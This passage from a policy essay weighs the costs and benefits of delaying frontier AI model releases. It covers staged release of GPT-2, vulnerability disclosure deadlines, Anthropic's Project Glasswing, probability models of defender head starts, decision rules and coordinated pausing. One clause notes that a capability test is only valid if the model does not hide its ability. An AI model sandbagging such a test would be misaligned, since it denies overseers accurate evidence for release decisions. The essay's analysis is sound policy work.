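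MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported other verdicts. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, said that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also staged the release of a text generator, praised the intention but questioned the fanfare. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, was the most favourable, calling the staged release "a useful experiment".

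The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model on principle, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in 2019 that the field needed to create examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Looking back in 2024, he was warier of using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024).

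Most of the partners' work would have gone about as well with a public model. The one clear advantage of doing it before release was that OpenAI could still have changed its mind. Once the weights were public, the same findings could have influenced only the next model. Nothing the partners found stopped the release.

A developer can also lose control of the schedule. Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that Stability AI at first offered only hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. Solaiman notes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

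### Disclosure deadlines

Software security has a long-standing answer to the question of how long to wait. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a company's program. If she publishes it at once, attackers learn about it before the company has fixed it. If she promises to stay silent until it is fixed, the company may put off the work, since its customers will bear much of the damage from an attack.

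Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this problem in *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (2008). In their model, a coordinator chooses how long to keep the flaw secret, and the software's vendor chooses when to repair it. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, they found that the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a repair and short enough to make the vendor act. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30. If the vendor finishes sooner, the finder customarily waits about 45 days after the repair comes out so that users can install it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

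The secrecy helps only if attackers don't already know about the flaw and won't find it before the vendor repairs it. After that, users need time to install the repair before attackers work backwards from it to the flaw. AI makes all of these conditions less likely to hold. Several people with similar models can find the same flaw independently, and attackers can now turn a published repair into a working attack within hours instead of days or weeks.

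The analogy that failed for GPT-2 fits the flaw-finding model much better, because most programs have somebody who can repair them. But a human researcher usually reports one flaw to one vendor, while a model can produce thousands of reports for people who never asked for them. A deadline can make a reluctant company hurry, but it can't speed up a volunteer who is already working as fast as his free time allows.

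The same reasoning applies to the release date. If the developer tells maintainers that the public will get the model in 90 days, they know how long they have to make repairs. Postponing the release whenever repairs run late would give them less reason to meet the date, but never postponing could let attackers use the model to find flaws that haven't been fixed. It would be sensible to copy the convention of 90 days plus one limited extension.

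### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic gave outside defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic expected others to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to start before then.

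The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners could scan their own systems and open-source code. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’* reported that Anthropic expected their work to include searching for flaws and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

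By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's public dashboard that day, as quoted by the software security site Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws that the company had disclosed to 281 open-source projects. As far as Anthropic knew, the projects had patched 97 of them, or 6 percent. Anthropic concluded that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and repair flaws, rather than on how fast they could find them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to write patches.

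The May figure was low partly because the programme was only 45 days old and the usual deadline is 90 days. Timing is less of an excuse for the September figures. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's ledger five months into the programme. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, 0.8 percent of the total, and another 2,096 as reported to a maintainer but not confirmed as fixed. It listed 245 as withdrawn, more than had been fixed. Only 9.8 percent of all findings had reached a maintainer.

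Those percentages imply a total of about 26,000 findings. Many of the unchecked findings may have been false alarms, so 0.8 percent probably understates the share of real flaws that maintainers had fixed. The pace is still worrying, because at 202 repairs in five months, or about 40 a month, maintainers would need more than four years to work through the 2,096 findings they had already received.

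Mozilla, by contrast, used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of the model, according to *The Oracle's Gambit*. That is more flaws than the whole ledger listed as fixed in September. Mozilla employs people who know the Firefox code, and it can send repairs straight to its users, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers and on other companies to pass their repairs on. Early access was therefore most useful to defenders who were already well organised.

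Even a thorough search with one model may miss flaws that a later model can find. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, Mozilla had found only about a tenth as many flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model. A defender-first window gives defenders time to fix the flaws that one model finds, but the developer of the next model may need to provide another.

It is unclear how many of the Glasswing flaws other models could have found. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks Anthropic's publicity has misled people. He denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and complained that Anthropic asked for trust instead of publishing details, but he gave no test results there. Mozilla found ten times as many flaws with Mythos as with Opus 4.6, which is evidence of an improvement, although Mozilla may also have searched harder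 the second time, and Opus 4.6 is only one older model. The security firms that found the open model GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at finding flaws give Schneier some support, but they didn't test it on the Glasswing flaws.

A fair test would be to give several models the unrepaired versions of the programs, with the same budget and instructions, and count how many of the known flaws each one finds. Anthropic has good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but once users have had time to install a repair, it could publish enough for others to run the test. If free models find most of the same flaws, attackers could have found them too, so withholding Mythos protected very little, though the repairs were just as urgent.

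Outsiders also had trouble tracing results to the programme. VulnCheck had earlier counted 40 public vulnerability records credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing. Finders usually keep flaws secret until they are repaired, so public records appear late and the count was weak evidence that little was happening. It does show that a defender-first window is hard to judge from outside while it is still open.

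### Who gets early access

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations, roughly quadrupling its size. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the decision followed several weeks of work with partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Every new member had to meet Anthropic's requirements.

Even 200 organisations are a small part of the world's defenders. The named launch partners were all large American companies apart from the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. A hospital or small software maker outside the programme benefited only if a member fixed software it used. An early public release, which Lifland would have preferred, would have given them access too.

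Widening access carries its own risk, because each new member gives outsiders another possible way in, and one group reportedly got into Mythos on its first day. Strict entry requirements will reduce leaks, but the small organisations that most need help will find them hardest to meet. Anthropic could partly avoid the problem by having members scan the software of organisations outside the programme, as it did with open-source code.

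The developer also chooses who may examine its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. If the developer chooses, auditors might hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing access. The same worry applies to Glasswing's members, who have the best evidence about whether Mythos is as good as Anthropic claims and a strong interest in staying in the programme. Setting up a board would take longer than a three-month hold, so the board would have to exist before the hold began.

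### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit*, which Christoph Landolt and colleagues published in July 2026, gives a mathematical argument for letting defenders start first. It describes a game in which a laboratory moves first. The laboratory can release a new model to the defender and the attacker at once, give the defender a head start of as many weeks as it chooses, or withhold the model from both. The defender and the attacker then compete over a small number of software flaws for 48 weeks.

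The defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work out an attack from the shipped repair. Each player attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the model it has. A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average.

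Landolt's group estimated that an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31 percent chance each week of finding a flaw and then a 26 percent chance each week of turning it into an attack. An attacker working on one flaw therefore needs about 7 weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while a defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a repair. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender finishes first on average. The table gives these averages for several pairs of models. They leave out the time users need to install the repair and the possibility that the attacker uses the repair to work out an attack.

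| Models in use | Attacker is ready | Defender ships a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

In the full game, the gap between the two sides' models matters most. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, both became faster and the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's total loss hardly changed, falling from 13.8 to 13.2. (A loss of 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that no user has repaired.)

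Giving the defender a head start helped much more. When there were two flaws, the laboratory's best choice for Mythos Preview was to give the defender exclusive access to the model for 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this reduced the defender's loss by 3.48, about a quarter, and lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding the model from both sides did worse, because it gave the defender no advantage.

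Landolt's group estimated the weekly probabilities behind these results rather than measuring them. It gave benchmark results and other evidence to five copies of GPT-5.1, which played experts such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and averaged their estimates. When the group varied the estimates according to how much the copies disagreed, a head start was still the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the pair of models. But five copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so their disagreement is a poor measure of how wrong they could be.

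The results in the table depend heavily on those estimates. With GPT-4o the defender ships first despite having more steps, because the panel rated that model better at writing and testing repairs than at writing attacks. The attacker pulls ahead with newer models because the panel thought their ability to write attacks had improved proportionally more. It put the weekly chance of writing an attack at 26 percent, up from 4 percent, while the chance of testing a repair successfully rose from 12 percent to 37 percent. If the panel overestimated the growth in attack ability, an equal release would be less dangerous than it appears in the game, but a head start would still help the defender.

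The 168-day figure deserves even less weight. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best window was 12 weeks, half as long, and Glasswing involved thousands of flaws. The group also had no data on what a week of delay costs a laboratory, so it chose a value for which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. The attacker in the game also can't get the new model early by stealing it or finding a substitute. Landolt's group says that its results support a strategy and don't give a precise duration.

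One finding does match what happened in Project Glasswing. When the group varied each ability separately, the defender's success in writing and testing repairs affected the results most. A developer with money for a defender-first window will probably achieve more by paying people to test and install repairs than by finding more flaws.

### The chance that defenders finish in time

Commey's model of withholding adds the possibility that attackers find a substitute before the window closes. Commey gives the probability that defenders deploy their repairs before either of those things happens as

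P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish deploying, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers find a substitute if there were no time limit. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one of these happens before the window closes.

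Suppose the developer in the invented example expects maintainers to take two months on average to write repairs and get users to install them, so μ is 0.5 a month. Suppose also that skilled attackers need five months on average to find a substitute, so λ is 0.2. With a three-month window, P is 0.5/0.7 × (1 − e^(−2.1)), or about 63 percent. There is a 25 percent chance that attackers find a substitute first and a 12 percent chance that neither side finishes within the three months.

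| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 3 months | 63% |
| 2 months | 5 months | 6 months | 70% |
| 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | 33% |
| 8 months | 5 months | 3 months | 24% |
| 8 months | 5 months | 6 months | 33% |
| 4 months | 5 months | 3 months | 41% |

Doubling the window from three months to six adds only 7 percentage points in the first case, and even an unlimited window couldn't raise the chance above 71 percent. If attackers can find a substitute in a month, the chance falls to 33 percent, and a longer window hardly helps. Slow defenders gain from a longer window, but they gain more from help to work faster. If they take eight months on average, doubling the window raises the chance from 24 to 33 percent, while halving the time they need raises it to 41 percent.

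The formula assumes that defenders are equally likely to finish in any week, including the first. But real repairs take a minimum amount of time to write, test and install. If every defender needed exactly two months, a one-month window would achieve nothing, although the formula gives it a 36 percent chance. A three-month window would then have a 67 percent chance, slightly better than the formula's figure. The developer should therefore find out the least time maintainers realistically need, and treat any shorter window as useless for this purpose.

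P also applies to only one typical deployment by a defender who has the model. If the selected defenders look after only 40 percent of the affected software, and the chance is 63 percent, about a quarter of all the affected software (0.4 × 0.63) gets an exclusive head start. Commey's formula leaves out leaks from selected defenders and repairs that don't work, both of which reduce the benefit. It also leaves out defenders outside the group who find their own substitutes.

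A developer can turn these considerations into a plan before the hold begins. Commey suggests tying the release to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems, covered open-source components, and support for organisations that couldn't ship a repair on their own. The developer of the flaw-finding model might check its reports before sending them, so that maintainers don't waste time on false alarms, and send the most serious ones first. It could also pay contractors to write repairs for projects with no staff, and agree with the makers of operating systems and cloud services on how to distribute the repairs. If maintainers can repair 40 flaws a month, the developer should choose the 120 most important ones for a three-month window and not count the thousands of others as protected.

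The developer may not have to build all of this itself. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to receive flaws found with AI, verify and rank them, and pass them to government and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun taking in reports but had published no figures on how long repairs took.

### Why biology may differ

Giving defenders early access works well only where they can finish their work in months. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but many defences in biology take years. Someone has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine against a new virus, then give it to people one at a time. Better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment also take a long time to put in place.

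Suppose a biological defence takes five years on average and attackers need a year to find a substitute for the withheld model. By Commey's formula, a three-month window has about a 4 percent chance of giving defenders a head start, and even an unlimited one has only about a 17 percent chance. These times are invented, but the chances stay low as long as substitutes arrive much sooner than defences. Some measures would be quicker, such as stricter checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and a short hold might be useful if one were nearly ready.

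Lifland thinks a model can refuse dangerous requests in biology without hurting defenders much. If so, developers may have a better option there than in software security, where a maintainer who wants to repair a flaw has to ask for nearly the same help as someone who wants to exploit it. Most doctors and vaccine researchers don't need instructions for making a virus more dangerous. A developer could therefore release the model but have it refuse to give those instructions for as long as the danger lasts, with separate access for the few researchers who need them.

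## Weighing the cost of delay against the harm averted

A three-month hold on the flaw-finding model gives defenders about a 63 percent chance of repairing a typical flaw before attackers find a substitute. To decide whether the hold is worthwhile, the developer must compare the harm it would avert with what everyone gives up during the wait.

### What a delay costs

During a delay, customers still have the old model, so they lose only the extra work the new one would have let them do. The developer can estimate this loss by giving each model to a random half of a test group and comparing what the two halves get done. What customers pay is another clue, since people rarely pay more for a service than it is worth to them. Many could also switch to another model. Good substitutes make a delay less useful, but they also reduce what legitimate users lose.

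Defenders outside the selected group lose time to repair their software. The developer could estimate this loss by counting the maintainers it turns away and comparing how many flaws similar maintainers repair with and without the model. According to Commey, nobody has measured how often a provider's filters block legitimate security work or how long it takes to get an exception. To reduce these blocks and delays, he suggests an emergency mode for identified incident responders, with secure logs, a later review and authorisation tied to one case.

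His simulation suggests that such losses matter a lot. Controlled access was the best policy in 31.5 percent of cases when the benefits of wider release were in the lowest quarter of his range, but in only 6.5 percent when they were in the highest quarter. Varying how fast attackers obtain substitutes changed that share less.

A developer that delays a model loses income. The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before offering shares publicly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A three-month hold could therefore take up half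 of the period when a model earns most, though the old model would keep earning for longer if nothing replaced it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted that many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed while its income depends on use. It therefore can't save much by selling less.

Falling behind rivals also appears to be expensive. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 145 percent to 45 percent in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes this mainly to customers liking Anthropic's models less than its competitors', though seasonal demand may explain part of the drop.

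None of these figures gives the cost of a particular delay, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's word for it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and might also affect its revenue growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). But companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would lose.

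Some of the income a developer loses by delaying a release goes to its rivals. This is a loss to the developer but not to society, so a government should leave it out when estimating the cost of the delay. Lost revenue also shouldn't be added to the full value of the work customers couldn't do, because that value already includes it.

A hold also concentrates access among the developer and its chosen partners. Those with access are easy to count, and the share of the affected software they maintain is fairly easy to estimate, but their advantage over everyone left out is hard to measure. Commey points out that restricted access protects a laboratory's subscription income and its control over customers whether or not it gives defenders more time, so a laboratory may restrict a model for longer than is good for society.

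A delayed release gives the public a larger jump in capability, so employers, schools and security teams have more to adjust to at once. The developer can measure the jump by comparing the new model's test scores with those of the last public model. Estimating the jump's cost in money would require comparing the problems that followed large and small jumps, and there have been too few similar releases to do that. Publishing test results during the delay would at least make the jump less surprising.

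### A simple decision rule

A delay is worthwhile if

p × r × H > C.

A delay breaks even when p, the probability that the model enables the harm, equals C/(r × H), where C is the cost of the delay, r is the share of the harm that the delay averts, and H is the loss if the harm occurs.

Suppose the invented model could enable attacks costing $50 billion, and a three-month hold costs $600 million. Suppose a head start averts half the harm, because some users never install repairs and some attackers have other methods. With a 63 percent chance of a head start, r, the expected share of harm averted, is about 0.31. If the model is dangerous, the hold averts about $15.7 billion of harm on average, so it breaks even when the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.6/15.7, or about 3.8 percent.

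| Case | Chance of a head start | Share of harm averted (r) | Break-even p | Expected harm averted if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 63% | 0.31 | 3.8% | $780 million |
| Attackers find substitutes in 1 month | 33% | 0.16 | 7.3% | $410 million |
| Defenders need 8 months | 24% | 0.12 | 10% | $300 million |

A developer that puts the probability at 5 percent should hold the model in the base case and release it in the other two. But delaying a flagship model could cost far more than $600 million, which is less than 4 percent of the $16.8 billion that thezvi gives for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The break-even probability in the base case would rise to 19 percent either if the hold cost $3 billion or if the attacks would do $10 billion of damage instead of $50 billion.

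Since 5 percent is so close to the break-even figures, the developer should test before deciding. In the base case, a three-month hold without a test has an expected net gain of about $180 million. A positive result on the fairly accurate test described earlier raises the probability to 32 percent, which is high enough to justify the hold in every row of the table. A negative result lowers it to 0.6 percent, which is too low to justify the hold in any row. Holding the model only after a positive result raises the expected net gain to about $620 million, so the test is worth up to $440 million, provided that the model doesn't hide its ability. A two-week hold to run the test would cost about $90 million at the same rate.

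The rule also applies to extensions. In the base case, lengthening the window from three months to six raises the chance of a head start only from 63 to 70 percent, which averts another $1.9 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. If the extra three months cost another $600 million, the break-even probability for the extension is about 31 percent. The break-even probability for the full six months is 6.8 percent, and someone who looked only at that figure might approve an extension that wasn't worth its cost.

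A hold can pass the test and still be the wrong choice if a narrower measure does better. Suppose the developer released the model but kept flaw-finding switched off for three months. This might cost only $100 million. It might avert four-fifths as much harm as the full hold, because some users would get around the restriction. At a probability of 5 percent, the expected net gain would be about $530 million, almost three times that of the full hold.

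So far H has included everyone's losses. In Commey's model, a private developer weighs its profit against only the share of harm it bears. If the developer expected to bear a tenth of the damage and all of the $600 million, its private break-even probability in the base case would be 38 percent, ten times the figure for society. A developer that cared only about its own finances would then release the model even after a positive test.

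### Waiting for evidence before an irreversible step

The rule treats the decision as final, but a developer that waits can still release the model later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why this matters when the alternative is irreversible. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build on wild land. If it builds now and learns next year that the land was more valuable wild, it can't restore the land. If it waits, it can act on what it learns. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value, often called option value, that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

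Waiting has option value only if evidence that could change the decision is likely to arrive in the meantime. Sometimes people have to gather that evidence themselves. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares waiting with running a limited pilot for companies deciding when to adopt AI. Waiting lets a company see how the technology develops before it spends money it can't recover. A pilot costs something now, and is worth it only if what the company learns makes a later full deployment more valuable. Giving a model to a small group of outside testers is a similar investment.

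The value of waiting is greater for open weights than for a hosted model. Suppose the flaw-finding model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, another month of tests would show for certain whether it is, and a month's delay costs $200 million. This example ignores substitutes. If the developer publishes the weights now, the expected loss is 5 percent of $50 billion in damage, or $2.5 billion, so it should wait. If it offers a hosted model instead and can withdraw it after a month, attackers may have done only a twentieth of the damage by then. The expected loss is then $125 million, less than the cost of waiting, so the developer should release the model and watch it closely.

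In reality the difference is smaller, because withdrawing a model doesn't return stolen data and the developer may not notice the misuse within a month. But the example supports offering hosted access before publishing weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, opening hosted access 11 days before it published the weights. A developer that wanted to use such a period as a safeguard would probably need longer, and should decide beforehand which findings would stop publication.

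Waiting can cause irreversible losses too, such as an attack that defenders could have prevented if they had had access. Commey also allows for sudden losses from controlled access, such as a break-in at the provider. Controlled access was the best option in 25.8 percent of cases when these losses were in the lowest quarter of his assumed range, and in 12.7 percent when they were in the highest quarter.

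### Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have studied the larger problem of how quickly a whole economy should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that it won't happen. In the model, a sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck, and how much damage it would then suffer.

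Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and each sector using the technology has a 50 percent chance of being stuck with it. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because, in this model, a more powerful technology also does more damage, and when growth is fast, a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come. If the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

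This supports gradual adoption more than it supports a brief hold. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, ten years without a disaster would lower the probability from 20 to about 13 percent, but three months would lower it only to 19.8 percent. A developer can't learn much in three months just by waiting to see whether anything goes wrong, so it needs to run tests or make repairs to progress faster.

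Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy in their model is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely while barring the most dangerous ones until a set date. Some version of this rule always does better than leaving companies alone. Releasing an AI model while withholding one dangerous function follows the same principle.

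In their model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. In Gans's model, people learn only through use, so the more widely they adopt a harmful technology, the more likely they are to discover the harm.

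Suppose a technology brings a benefit *b* in each of two periods, and does damage *d*, greater than *b*, in each period if it is harmful. Let μ be the probability that it is harmful, and let δ be the weight people give to the second period. If everyone adopts the technology now, they find out whether it is harmful and can abandon it in time for the second period. The expected value is

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*.

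With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a weight of 0.9, immediate adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below about 49 percent. Counting only the first period, it would have to be below 33 percent. At 45 percent, people expect to lose 0.35 in the first period but to gain about 0.5 in the second, because by then they will use the technology only if it is harmless. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a formula with a higher threshold, apparently because of a sign error. The 49 percent here follows from the expression above.)

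If nobody can abandon the technology after adopting it, full adoption is best under the same numbers only when the probability of harm is below about 21 percent. At 45 percent, it is best not to adopt at all. Gans's argument for going ahead therefore depends heavily on being able to abandon the technology later.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real-world use. Gans's argument fits Gemini's image feature well because users exposed its faults within about three weeks and Google could switch it off. It fits the flaw-finding model less well because the developer can learn a lot before release by testing the model on real programs, although those tests can't show how many criminals would use it. Learning through public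 use may come too late if the weights are open or the harm arrives all at once.

In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for a regulator that knows less than developers, who have little reason to report their beliefs honestly. A fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation can give the regulator the best guaranteed result. For a single AI model, a trial with a limited number of users would apply the same idea.

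### When the possible loss is extreme

The decision rule works reasonably well for a $50 billion loss whose probability people can estimate, but badly for an unprecedented disaster that might kill millions of people or everyone. For such a disaster, a tiny change in an unreliable estimate of the probability can reverse the answer.

Some people respond by prioritizing the avoidance of catastrophe. Under a rule called maximin, a decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad. This would be absurd as a general rule, since any car journey could end in death. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drew on the philosopher John Rawls to limit it to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, people care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is both realistic and unacceptable.

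A short delay to a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus fits these conditions fairly well. Users would get the same model a few months later, whereas deaths from a pandemic would be irreversible. The people estimating the risk may also work for the company that wants to release the model. Some of this argument holds even without risk aversion. The decision-maker in Acemoglu and Lensman's model cares only about expected outcomes, yet any chance of large, irreversible damage justifies waiting longer, even if the expected damage is small.

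Critics object that the same reasoning could block almost anything, because nobody can prove that the chance of catastrophe is zero. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries risks. For example, a delayed AI model might have found the security flaw that a hostile state later uses to shut down hospitals. Gardiner's condition that the outcome be realistic addresses part of this objection, but people will still disagree about which outcomes are realistic.

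Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay can also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a far more capable AI might cure. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation when waiting is also dangerous. His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone were above about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

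Bostrom finds that waiting is often best if safety improves over time, though usually for no more than a few years. Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves very quickly. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

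Bostrom's figures count only people alive today. He argued in 2003 that if future generations count too, even a very long delay could in theory be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. His calculation also concerns superintelligence as a whole, and a hold on one flaw-finding model wouldn't postpone every medical advance by three months. Anyone using his argument against a particular hold has to estimate how much progress that hold would delay.

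Lifland estimated that delaying one training run by six weeks would delay AI progress overall by two or three days. Under the extreme assumption that AI would otherwise prevent every death, a three-day delay would result in 510,000 deaths. It would save as many lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 16,000. Nobody can measure the effect of a six-week delay on that chance so precisely, so better arithmetic won't settle the disagreement over whether the delay is justified.

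The precautionary argument is most convincing for a short hold before an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a model that could realistically lead to mass death. It is much weaker for an open-ended hold on a hosted model, because the downsides of delay keep growing and the developer could withdraw the model if new evidence appeared. In the invented example, a $50 billion loss would be severe but not catastrophic in this sense, so the developer should use the ordinary rule and focus on improving its estimates of p and r.

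## Who can impose a delay: one developer, several, or a government

In the invented example, the chance of danger had to be ten times higher for a delay to be worthwhile for the developer than for society. The same evidence can therefore justify a delay from a government's point of view but not from the developer's. However, a government may know less about the model than the developer does, and may have no legal power to stop its release.

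### One developer

A developer can hold back its own model as soon as it decides to, without anyone's permission. It also knows the model best, since it has the test results, the training records and the plans for the successor. It knows less about the people who might misuse the model and about what its rivals have finished but not announced.

Senior executives usually decide whether to delay, with advice from the company's safety staff. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees them. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

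A board's formal authority may not be enough to impose a delay. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute showed how quickly employees and investors can overturn a decision that a board has the authority to make, although it wasn't about holding back a particular model. A board that wanted a three-month hold against its chief executive's wishes could expect similar resistance.

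A developer has an obvious conflict of interest when it wants to release a model, but it may also have one when it calls for delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, talking of a $30 trillion market, and coming off two consecutive profitable quarters. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself. A leading company might welcome rules that slow everyone, since they would help it keep its lead.

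A developer's own delay is also easy to lift, because the people who imposed it can change their minds. Some safety policies even allow the company to set aside its own standards because of what a rival does. An outside body can make the company keep its promise to delay only if the company has given it that power by contract or a law requires the delay.

### Several developers: coordinated pausing

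If one developer holds back its flaw-finding model, its rivals can carry on. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme in which other companies would also stop related work if one company's model failed a test. Unlike the pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested that year, this one would start only when a particular model failed.

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. An outside organisation could design the tests, run them, or do both.
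2. A developer whose model fails stops training it and doesn't deploy it. It also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and doesn't publish related research that could help others build one.
3. The developer tells the other companies directly, announces the result publicly, or tells a third party that passes it on. The others then take the same measures with their own similar models.
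4. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The companies resume work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing a test and which models count as similar. They want a high threshold for failure because a pause is so intrusive, but too high a threshold would miss dangerous models. The meaning of "similar" matters just as much for the invented model. If it means any model of about the same size, one company's failed test could stop most of the industry. If it instead means any model that finds the same flaws, somebody would have to test the rivals' models before knowing which to pause.

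The scheme also depends on keeping models on company servers, so Alaga and Schuett say participants shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models. Companies whose business is publishing weights would probably stay out. When a delay is useless because people can use another model instead, that model is often one of theirs.

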